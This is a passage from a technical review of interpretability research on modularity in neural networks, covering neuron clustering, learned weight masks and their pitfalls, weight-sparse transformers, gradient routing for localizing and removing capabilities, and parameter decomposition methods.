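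The experiment also suggests why dropout lowered the normalized cut in the earlier work. Dropout raised Q more than any other form of regularization, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. A high modularity score can therefore come from redundant neurons as well as from groups that perform different functions.

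Removing a group is a more direct test. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, grouped neurons by correlated activity in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. In one task, a network saw two fluctuating signals and had to decide which came from the distribution with the higher mean. They found four groups. One was active when the accumulated evidence favored the first signal, one when it favored the second, and the other two followed a cue for when to wait. They then cut each group's outgoing connections and measured accuracy separately for trials with each correct answer. From this and related tests, they concluded that the groups contribute differently to the computation.

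They also measured how much detail the grouping loses. When they replaced each neuron's activity with its group's average, the result had a mean correlation with the original activity of 0.71 in this task and 0.69 in another. The groups therefore capture much of what the neurons do, but neurons in the same group are not interchangeable. The researchers also found that, in feed-forward networks, they could infer a neuron's response group from its incoming weights. That fits the sum-and-difference example, where incoming weights determine the response groups and outgoing weights determine the effect groups.

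### Whether separate groups do separate jobs

Even a clear structural division does not guarantee different functions, because the cut does not depend on the size of the inputs. Suppose that in the two-chain network, the first input ranges up to 100 and the second only up to 1. The second hidden neuron then receives up to 100 through the weak cross-link and at most 4 through its own chain. The second chain now mainly processes the first input, although the cut is still 0.12, which is low enough to suggest that the chain works mostly alone.

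Béna and Goodman asked how weak the connections between two groups must be before the groups specialize. Their study, cited earlier under its later title, first appeared in 2021 as *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They joined two densely connected subnetworks by a limited number of connections and trained them on a task that required communication. The subnetworks specialized only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. Lange and colleagues interpret the study as showing that even extreme sparsity does not always guarantee separate functions. In the 2020 experiments, outgoing edges made up at least 43% of the average group's volume, so by either interpretation the groups were far less separated than specialization requires.

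*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to create separation between groups of neurons during training. The researchers defined *clusterability* as the share of a layer's squared weights that connect neurons in the same group. If weights are spread evenly over k equal groups, this share is 1/k. They first applied spectral clustering to ordinary networks and found little structure. They then added clusterability to the training objective to reward the network for keeping its weights inside the groups. They fixed the groups in advance as arbitrary blocks of neighbouring neurons, because starting from the spectral clusters brought no lasting benefit. They measured the effect in Pythia-70m, a small language model.

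| Number of groups | Even spread | Before fine-tuning | After two epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With four or eight groups, the ordinary model was no more clustered than it would be if its weights were spread evenly. Clusterability also depends on how neurons are scaled. For the input weights of the two-chain network, it is 32/33, or 0.97, before the rescaling and 0.94 after. That difference is small compared with the change in Pythia, so rescaling alone probably could not have produced the change in Pythia.

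The second version of the study reported that the resulting groups specialize. The researchers tested whether a group was sufficient by switching off the other three, and whether it was necessary by switching off that group alone. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. They also divided the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model, into four groups. They reported that one or two groups were enough for most predictions, while a model fine-tuned on the same text without the clusterability objective often needed three or four.

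The third version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes instead that the modular models are no more specialized than ordinary ones. It does not explain the reversal, but two changes to the evidence probably matter. One is a new comparison with a non-modular CIFAR-10 classifier. The second version had shown which labels each group of neurons could handle, but only for the modular classifier. Any division of neurons into four groups will leave some groups better at some labels than others, so that result could not show that modular training caused the differences.

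The other change concerns the GPT-2 result. The main text of the second version describes the plotted number as how many groups a prediction needs. Its appendix describes a different count, in which the researchers switched on one group at a time and recorded how many of the four failed to give the right prediction alone. The difference matters a great deal:

| Groups that fail alone | What it means for one prediction |
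|---|---|
| 4 | No single group is enough |
| 3 | Exactly one group can do it, as a specialist would |
| 1 | Three different groups can each do it |

According to the appendix, the modular model had more predictions with a count of 1. For those predictions, three of the four groups were interchangeable, which is evidence of redundancy and against specialization. The ordinary model had more predictions with a count of 4, about 30% compared with about 1% in the modular model. This shows that the modular model's groups were more self-sufficient, but two disconnected copies of the same network would be self-sufficient too. The paper's third version redefines the plotted number, and the new definition again conflicts with the appendix, so the GPT-2 figures are weak evidence for either conclusion.

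The second version also reported that the circuit for each label had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier than in the modular one. Smaller circuits could be easier to study, but they are not evidence that the groups have different functions. With four equal groups, only a quarter of the possible connections in a layer lie inside a group. Training that pushes the other three quarters towards zero leaves fewer useful weights for any circuit, whether or not the groups specialize.

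### Neuron groups in large language models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied response grouping to whole language models in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. They studied the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. They sorted the MLP neurons and a collection of prompts into groups at the same time, pairing each group of neurons with the group of prompts that activates it most. The aim was to find, for example, a set of neurons that is especially active on programming questions, without telling the algorithm which prompts are about programming.

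Their starting point is a table with one row for each neuron and one column for each prompt. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the prompt's tokens, standardized so that neurons with large and small activations are comparable. Standardizing also cancels any rescaling of a neuron, so this method avoids the failure of the normalized cut. The algorithm tries to maximize the product of two quantities:

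- the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt in the same module, and
- a balance score, K / Σ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|), where K is the number of modules, and |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and prompts in module k.

The balance score falls sharply if any module becomes very small. Without it, the algorithm could reach a high average activation with one very large module and several tiny ones. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the module that raises the product most. It then does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until no neuron or prompt moves.

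The resulting modules look meaningful. With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, one corresponds to algorithmic programming and another to writing. With twenty, the programming module splits into parts such as code analysis and system programming, and the writing module into creative, formal and professional writing. The researchers got these labels by having language models summarize the prompts that activate each module most. With five modules, neurons for information retrieval are mostly in the lower layers, while mathematics and code use neurons in deeper layers.

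A heatmap of the modules in the 7-billion-parameter model shows high activation where neuron groups meet their own prompts and low activation elsewhere. The researchers present this as clear evidence of separate functions, but the grouping procedure would produce some of this pattern in any data. For example, if two neurons have random activations on two prompts, there are two ways to pair neurons with prompts, and choosing the pairing with the higher total guarantees that matched pairs are at least as active on average as mismatched ones. The modules also cannot overlap, because the algorithm must assign every neuron to exactly one. The researchers describe this as a simplification that records each neuron's primary function, but it hides the other functions of a polysemantic neuron.

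A better test is whether the modules' activations predict the category of prompts that the classifier has not seen. The researchers summarized each prompt by the average activation of each module and trained a linear classifier to predict which of seven categories the prompt belonged to, such as mathematics or translation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was 75.4% accurate with ten modules from the new method, compared with 73.4% for the best of five standard clustering methods. With twenty modules, accuracy was 81.8% and 79.9%. The new method also scored higher on its own objective, by a wider margin, but that is less informative because the other methods were not designed to maximize it.

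These accuracies need a comparison with random groups of neurons, because averages over almost any large groups may reveal something about a prompt's topic. In the 3-billion-parameter model, spectral clustering with five groups produced modules with an average activation of 0.001, compared with 0.533 for the new method. By the researchers' own criterion, the spectral clustering modules contained almost no shared activity, yet the classifier reached 36% accuracy with them. Guessing among seven equally common categories would give 14%. The new method reached 56%, so its modules are more informative, but the spectral clustering result suggests that part of this accuracy does not depend on finding good modules.

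The main text compares the modules only with those found by other clustering methods, not with random groups of the same size, and it reports no ablations. It therefore shows that the "programming" neurons are more active on programming prompts, but not whether the model needs them to write programs. Testing whether ablating these neurons harms programming more than other tasks could settle this, with random sets of neurons matched for size and layer as a control.

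## Picking out individual weights

Groups of neurons are too coarse to separate two functions that use the same neurons but different connections. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) compared neurons to wires, which can carry signals for several functions while the weights do the computing. They therefore defined a module as a set of individual weights that performs a stated function. To find the set, they trained a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove.

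### Learning a mask for one task

The procedure starts from a trained network. The researchers freeze its weights and choose a target task, usually a part of what the network already does, such as the additions in a network that both adds and multiplies. Gradient descent cannot adjust a list of zeros and ones directly, because the entries change in jumps. Each weight i therefore gets an adjustable number lᵢ that sets the probability of keeping it:

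P(keep weight i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)).

Every lᵢ starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9. At each step, the researchers draw four to eight random masks from these probabilities and run the masked network on examples of the target task. They minimize the error on the task plus a penalty, λ Σ lᵢ, which pushes every probability down. Without the penalty, weights that do nothing for the task would stay in the mask. To pass a gradient back through the jump between 0 and 1, they substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. By the end, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the researchers keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

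The mask contains only zeros and ones because values such as 0.3 or 7 could rescale the weights and so change the function. With a binary mask, rescaling a ReLU neuron also doesn't affect the search. The gradient that trains lᵢ is proportional to the weight multiplied by the loss gradient for that weight. Rescaling the neuron multiplies one of these factors by some number and divides the other by the same number, so their product stays the same.

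Running the network with only the weights in task A's mask shows whether those weights are sufficient for A and useless for B. Inverting the mask, so that it removes those weights and keeps the rest, shows whether A needs them and B does not. The overlap between two tasks' masks is harder to interpret. In one experiment, a network added or multiplied two-digit numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, which Csordás and colleagues took as some bias towards specialization. But multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if every addition weight also served multiplication, the shared weights would make up only 26% of the weights used by either operation.

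A second experiment tested whether networks reuse a module. The network received two separate pairs of numbers and had to add each pair, again modulo 100, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. The network could have used the same adder for both pairs. The table shows the accuracy after removing the weights in each mask, for a feed-forward network and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

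| Weights removed | Feed-forward, first pair | Feed-forward, second pair | LSTM, first pair | LSTM, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First pair's mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Second pair's mask | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The low numbers are not surprising, because each mask includes the only weights that connect its pair to the network's inputs. The high numbers are more informative, because the remaining weights still added the other pair almost perfectly even though nobody had optimized them for it. The network had therefore learned addition twice, so it has no single "module that adds."

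Csordás and colleagues found the same lack of reuse in networks that learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Only the first layer had to change between tasks, but the networks shared few later weights until they ran out of free ones. The researchers suggest that it is hard for ordinary networks to learn to route different inputs to the same module because the weights that move the data also transform it.

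They also found weights that served a single class in CIFAR-10 image classifiers. They trained a mask on nine of the ten classes, leaving the output layer intact. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but changed little on the others. Without the weights for airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. These experiments are early and used small networks, but later work still relies on learned masks.

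### Masks that create a function

A mask can produce a function that the full network never performed. Suppose five neurons receive a positive input x and contribute 0.9x, −1.7x, 2.3x, 0.4x and −0.6x to the output. The network computes their sum, 1.3x. Removing only the second neuron gives 3x, and removing only the third gives −x. These masks would score perfectly on tripling and negating x, respectively. Five neurons allow 32 masks, and each additional neuron doubles that number, so masking a large random network can produce a vast range of functions.

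Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, cites earlier studies in which masks made image models with random weights perform well. Similarly, the search in *Bigram Subnetworks* drew an ability from language models whose weights were largely untrained.

Drori then looked for the problem in trained language models, using learned masks over neurons and channels instead of over single weights. One task was to complete sentences with "he" or "she" to match a name, and a circuit of about 10 nodes did this well. Drori changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. About 30 nodes were enough to give these answers with over 95% accuracy.

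Pruning also changed what some of the remaining parts did. One node that had been active on male names became active on female names, with the opposite sign. An attention head that had attended specifically to the name instead averaged over the whole sentence, and the circuit worked only because the channels the head read from responded to little except names.

A mask can also select a shortcut that the model does not rely on. In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked equally well. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both people had the same gender, whereas the intact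 model gave it 81% on average.

This finding weakens a conclusion that Csordás and colleagues drew from a language task. They trained networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, then trained a mask on a subset of the commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping, and the masked network failed on commands that combined "jump" with other words. They reasoned that a general rule for "twice" should have survived in the mask because other commands needed it, and concluded that the original network used separate weights for particular combinations. But the penalty encourages removing any weights that the subset does not require, so the mask could have kept a shortcut that works on the subset and discarded part of a more general mechanism.

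The control on untrained weights described earlier is therefore worth running for any learned mask. Researchers can copy the architecture, fill each layer with random weights of the same typical size as the trained ones, and train a mask on the copy with the same data, penalty and number of steps. They should compare the two networks with the same number of weights kept. If the random copy performs much worse, that is evidence that training contributed to the ability. Drori's nonsense task is a useful second control because it keeps the trained weights and changes the task. The real task needed a third as many nodes as the nonsense task, which Drori considers somewhat reassuring.

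One commenter on Drori's post objected that a search through enough random pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but the shape of a screw is still informative. The objection fairly limits what the control can prove. If a mask on random weights succeeds, performance alone is weak evidence, but other evidence, such as the effect of removing the same weights from the intact network, can still support the claim.

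### Masks that fail under partial removal

A mask may reproduce the network's behavior and still pick out the wrong weights. In the five-neuron example, the second, third and fifth contributions add up to zero. A mask that removes all three leaves 0.9x and 0.4x, which add up to the original 1.3x, although the two largest contributions are gone. Removing the third neuron alone turns the output into −x, so the three neurons looked irrelevant only because the mask removed them together.

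A better test is to multiply each discarded part by its own random number between 0 and 1. If the parts are irrelevant, this changes nothing. In the example, the result can be anything from −x to 3.6x. Another commenter on Drori's post reported similar cancellations when pruning other graphs of language model computations, and recommended partial removals chosen at random or even chosen to do the most damage. The commenter added that the damaging choice should stay the same for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it can fit random noise on individual inputs and break even a correct circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues make robustness to such removals a training objective for their parameter components.

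Normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream to a standard size, can also hide errors. If pruning removes most of what the network writes to the stream, the final normalization amplifies what remains, so a weak signal for the right answer becomes strong. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the intact model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. In the him-or-her task, fixing the scaling improved generalization in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so it does not solve the problem by itself.

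Even an ideal search for a binary mask can only keep or remove each weight whole. If a weight of 5 is the sum of 3 for one function and 2 for another, the mask can give either function only 5 or 0. Some matrices therefore contain two mechanisms that no mask can separate. The possible masks also depend on the coordinates, so a set of weights that served one function may have no counterpart after a rotation of the residual stream, even if the rotation leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

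### Training a network with few weights

One way to avoid these problems is to train a network in which fewer functions have to share weights. Gao and colleagues did this by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They began with a *dense* network, in which almost all weights are nonzero, and reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

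Across the 20 tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Drori also found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three new tasks, but on the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. Gao and colleagues extracted their circuits with learned masks, so the doubts about masks apply to these circuits too. However, Drori set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which Drori thinks may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues also have better evidence than the masks' performance, because removing a circuit from the intact model badly harmed performance on the task, and they used the bracket circuit to correctly predict that the intact model would fail on long lists.

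The circuits are connected to the rest of the network. The four components at the center of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, and the task uses 9 of them. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Finding small circuits for chosen tasks therefore does not show what each surviving weight does on other text.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, addressed this question one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the predictions changed most, and gave those places to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short computer programs, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied:

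recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

They then restored the weight only where the description did not apply and calculated the same quantity, which they call the inverse. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it on digits leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. To pass, a description had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions. The second condition matters because a description that applied to a random half of the text would recover about half the effect and score 0.5.

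The study's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of weights in sparse transformers have a single short description of what they are used for. The share depends heavily on the test. This table gives the percentages of sampled nonzero weights that passed on text not used to write the descriptions:

| Model | One new text sample | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
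| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The range in the abstract matches neither column. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract about the same kind of comparison, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models, which matches the first column. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same, so the difference between sparse and dense models is more reliable than any single percentage.

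The descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can still divide a neuron's role into finer parts. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A weight can have a clear use even when a description of it fails. For a weight involved in closing quotation marks, the best description scored −0.98 when it could mention only the current token and 0.83 when it could also mention the eight tokens before it.

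Gao and colleagues estimate, however, that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. A sparse model also has different weights, and possibly different mechanisms, from the dense model that someone may want to understand.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate each layer's activity between them. In one sparse model, they changed a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that a change translated from a sparse model can steer the dense model, but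 they don't show which of the dense model's weights perform the task.

### Choosing which data update which weights

Instead of limiting the number of weights, researchers can decide in advance where a network will store a capability. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing how the error signal travels backwards during training. Normally, the derivative of the loss L for a node v adds up the signals from every node u that v feeds into. In *gradient routing*, each signal is first multiplied by a number m that depends on the training example:

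routed ∂L/∂v = Σ m(v→u) · (routed ∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v).

If every m is 1, this is ordinary training. An m of 0 blocks the training signal along that connection. The network still computes its output as usual, but the example updates only some of its weights.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They trained the first half of the code only on the digits 0 to 4 and the second half only on 5 to 9, and added a penalty that kept the code's values small. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant, so the second half contained little information about those digits.

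The boundaries are less exact in language models. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues restricted the updates from the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that coordinate was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. It is useful for removing a capability when the labels miss some relevant data. Because of absorption, however, the training labels do not fully define what the module does, so researchers still have to test it.

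Even when training confines a capability to certain weights, the rest of the network can come to depend on them. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested a version of gradient routing in which repeated passages updated one set of MLP neurons and all other text updated another. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were removed. As training continued, removing the neurons reserved for repeated passages increasingly damaged predictions on other text.

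Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in a way that addresses this dependence. Their version, *selective gradient masking*, reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons for a target subject, such as biology, and treats three kinds of training data differently:

| Training data | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target subject | All | Reserved weights only |
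| Labeled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The method in the middle row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. It also blocks updates to the weights themselves, whereas Cloud and colleagues blocked the training signal at neurons' outputs. Blocking the signal there protects the weights leading into a neuron, but the weights leading out of it can still change.

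Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and then set the weights reserved for biology to zero. At equal performance on other subjects, the resulting model predicted biology text less well than models trained without the biology articles. It took 92 million tokens to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. This suggests that zeroing the weights removed most of the knowledge instead of hiding it. Their method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. In a smaller test that separated Spanish from English, the model also predicted English less well than one trained without the Spanish data.

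AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, each with its own added module, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The model's shared core learns from a subject's data only with a set probability. According to the paper, raising that probability improves competence in the subject but makes the capability less modular. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

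*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The researchers add two small sets of weights, called adapters, to an existing model. When they detect unintended behavior, they update only one of them, the "forget" adapter, and double the size of its update to keep the overall strength of training the same. Otherwise, both adapters can learn. Separating the unintended behavior therefore depends on detecting at least some of it during training.

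Gradient routing makes it easy to support the claim that examples labeled as biology directly change only the reserved weights, provided that training blocks all of their updates to other weights. Some knowledge of biology may still be stored outside the reserved weights, because unlabeled examples can update the whole network. The method also does not show where an ordinary network stores biology, because researchers choose which weights to reserve for it before training.

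## Splitting the weights into directions

Masks cannot separate two mechanisms that share every weight, and this can happen in a layer with only four weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix

W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

where each inner bracket is a row. The input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 3), and the input (1, −1) gives (1, −1). A mask of zeros and ones has to keep all four weights for either input. For (1, 1), both outputs are the sum of a 2 and a 1. For (1, −1), the outputs are 2 − 1 and 1 − 2. Removing any weight changes the result.

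However, W is also the sum of two simpler matrices:

[[2, 1], [1, 2]] = [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]].

The matrix of 1.5s is 3 times a mechanism that reads and writes the direction (1, 1)/√2. The matrix takes the part of the input that lies along that direction and returns it three times as long. The matrix of 0.5s is 1 times a mechanism that reads and writes (1, −1)/√2. The matrix of 1.5s turns (1, −1) into zero and the matrix of 0.5s does the same to (1, 1), so only one mechanism is active on each of these inputs. Both mechanisms contribute to every weight in W. The 2 in the top left is 1.5 + 0.5, and the 1 beside it is 1.5 − 0.5.

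A *rank-one matrix* uvᵀ reads a single direction v and writes a single direction u. For an input x, it returns (v·x)u, where v·x is the sum of the products of matching entries of v and x. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, so W has rank two.

*Parameter decomposition* extends this idea to a whole network. It splits the network's weights into *parameter components* that add up to the original weights. Each component has one entry for every weight in the network, so it has a direction and a length in parameter space. Braun and colleagues, who introduced the approach in January 2025, define a mechanism as a component that meets further requirements. They chose parameter space partly because it includes everything from the full network to an all-zero component, which does nothing.

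The right split depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so a decomposition describes a network on a particular set of data. If the layer above received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best split would be by columns, into [[2, 0], [1, 0]] and [[0, 1], [0, 2]]. Each input would then need only one piece, instead of both pieces described earlier.

### Four requirements

In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues list four requirements. Each one excludes a decomposition that could meet the other three.

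- The components add up to the network's weights. Without this requirement, a component could describe a different network with the same outputs. For the neuron that computes 6x with weights of 2 and 3, a component with weights of 20 and 0.3 would reproduce every output but would not describe the neuron's actual weights.
- Each input needs as few components as possible. This excludes splitting W into its four separate weights, all of which are needed for both inputs.
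- The components that an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. This excludes a lookup table with a separate component for each data point.
- Each component is simple. Otherwise, the whole network could count as one component. It would add up to the right weights, and every input would need only one component, but nobody would have taken anything apart.

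The lookup table is the least obvious of these failures. For each data point, invent a component that gives the right output by itself, and declare it important for that data point and no other. Then add one more component, equal to whatever is missing from the sum, and declare it important for nothing. Anyone can do this without looking inside the network. For W and its two inputs, one such table is:

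| Component | Result for (1, 1) | Result for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| [[3, 0], [3, 0]], invented for (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| [[1, 0], [−1, 0]], invented for (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| [[−2, 1], [−1, 2]], the remainder | (−1, 1) | (−3, −3) |
| Sum | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |

For the input (1, 1), the component invented for (1, −1) and the remainder cancel each other, so removing both doesn't change the output. Removing only the remainder changes the output to (4, 2). The lookup table therefore passes a test that removes all unneeded components together but fails one that removes them in every combination. The cancelling neurons in earlier sections went undetected in the same way.

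The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the network's behavior on one input and another set accounts for its behavior on a second, the two sets together should account for both. Without this property, an explanation of bracket closing and an explanation of pronouns might each be correct alone but fail when combined.

Meeting all four requirements does not prove that a decomposition is the only correct one. In episode 41 of Filan's podcast AXRP, Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, said he had not decided whether a network has a true set of mechanisms or only a shortest description. Bushnaq and colleagues think many equally good decompositions may exist. The requirements can also conflict, since each input may need more components if the components are simpler, so researchers decide how much each requirement matters and look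 for the best compromise.

### From gradients to random masks

Braun and colleagues started from three of these requirements: the right sum, few components per input, and simplicity. Their *attribution-based* method begins with a set of components, each as large as the network and filled with random numbers. For each input, it runs the network and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the outputs. It combines these gradients with each component's entries to estimate how much that component matters, which is called its *attribution*. It then runs the network again using only the components with the highest attributions. Training adjusts the components so that this second run gives the same outputs as the original network and all the components add up to the original weights.

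A further penalty keeps the components simple by limiting their *singular values*. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices whose reading directions are perpendicular to each other, as are their writing directions. The singular values are the sizes of these rank-one matrices, and for W they are 3 and 1. The penalty raises each singular value of the components in use to a power below 1 and adds up the results. With a power of 0.5, the penalty for keeping W whole is √3 + 1, or about 2.73, on every input. Splitting W into its two rank-one matrices reduces the penalty to 1.73 on (1, 1) and 1 on (1, −1).

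Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms with small errors.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) identified three faults that made this method impractical for larger networks. The method needs enough memory to hold a full copy of the network for each component. The user must also choose in advance how many components an average input should use, and the method finds the right mechanisms only if that number is about right. Finally, gradient-based estimates of a component's importance can be wrong. Suppose a component contributes 3 to a sum that the network caps at 1. A small change to the component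 has no effect, so its attribution is zero, but removing it reduces the output from 1 to 0.

Their *stochastic* method replaces full-size components with *subcomponents*, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. A subcomponent of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with about 2.4 million for the whole matrix. Because every subcomponent already has rank one, the method does not need the penalty on singular values. This also avoids the earlier method's tendency to shrink the weights it learned.

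Instead of gradients, the method uses *causal importance*, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and input. If g is 0, removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. A subcomponent can be unimportant because the input has no extent in the direction it reads, or because a later ReLU neuron outputs zero with or without it. To test whether the importances are right, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

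m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. One with an importance of 0.6 varies between 0.6 and 1. This is how the requirement about removal in any combination entered the method. The attribution-based version tested only one combination, the removal of all the unneeded components at once.

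Measuring causal importance directly would require removing every possible combination of subcomponents. The stochastic method instead trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its importance from how far the input extends in the direction that the subcomponent reads. Predicting 1 every time would make all the outputs correct, so a penalty pushes the predictions toward zero. Training then determines how many subcomponents each input needs, so nobody has to choose the number beforehand. The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones that the attribution-based method struggled to decompose.

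In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager" than the first does. A function applied to each occurrence without its context has to give both the same importance, so they added an attention step that takes the other tokens into account.

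They also found that decomposing a network on only a few examples is risky. Most subcomponents are then unused, and training can form them into a new, smaller circuit that gives the right outputs. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time with their decomposed versions. Each decomposed layer then has to work with original layers around it, so it cannot rely on an encoding that only decomposed layers share.

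### The 2026 algorithm

Random masks can miss harmful combinations. Suppose 50 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1 and another 50 each shift it by −0.1. With all 100 present, the shifts cancel. Random masks typically leave a total shift of about 0.3. Removing only the 50 negative ones shifts the output by 5, but random sampling will almost never find that combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, a deliberate search found masks that made the outputs worse than random guesses. Their 2026 version, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, therefore includes such a search in training.

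The method writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where vᵢ is the direction that subcomponent i reads, uᵢ is the direction it writes, and Δ is the leftover, defined as whatever the subcomponents miss. This definition makes the sum exact. To prevent Δ from holding part of the computation, the method fixes its causal importance at zero, so the network has to work however much of Δ the masks remove. The method can use more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, which is how it separates mechanisms in superposition. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each MLP output matrix has a rank of at most 768 and received 3,584 subcomponents. All 24 matrices together received 38,912.

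One transformer predicts the causal importance of all these subcomponents at every token. It reads the inputs to all 24 matrices across the whole passage, including later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. If the method used the predictions directly as masks, a network of that size could encode the right answers in them. The researchers acknowledge that training on such masks would make nearly perfect outputs trivial and would reveal little about the original model. Drawing the masks from between g and 1 limits this problem, because the predictions set only the lower end of the range.

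After a short warm-up that fits the subcomponents to the weights, the method repeats these steps 400,000 times:

1. Run the original model on 64 passages of 512 tokens, record its outputs, and predict the causal importance of every subcomponent at every token.
2. Draw random values of r, build the masks, and run the model with the masked weights. The masks apply to a random selection of the matrices and can differ from token to token.
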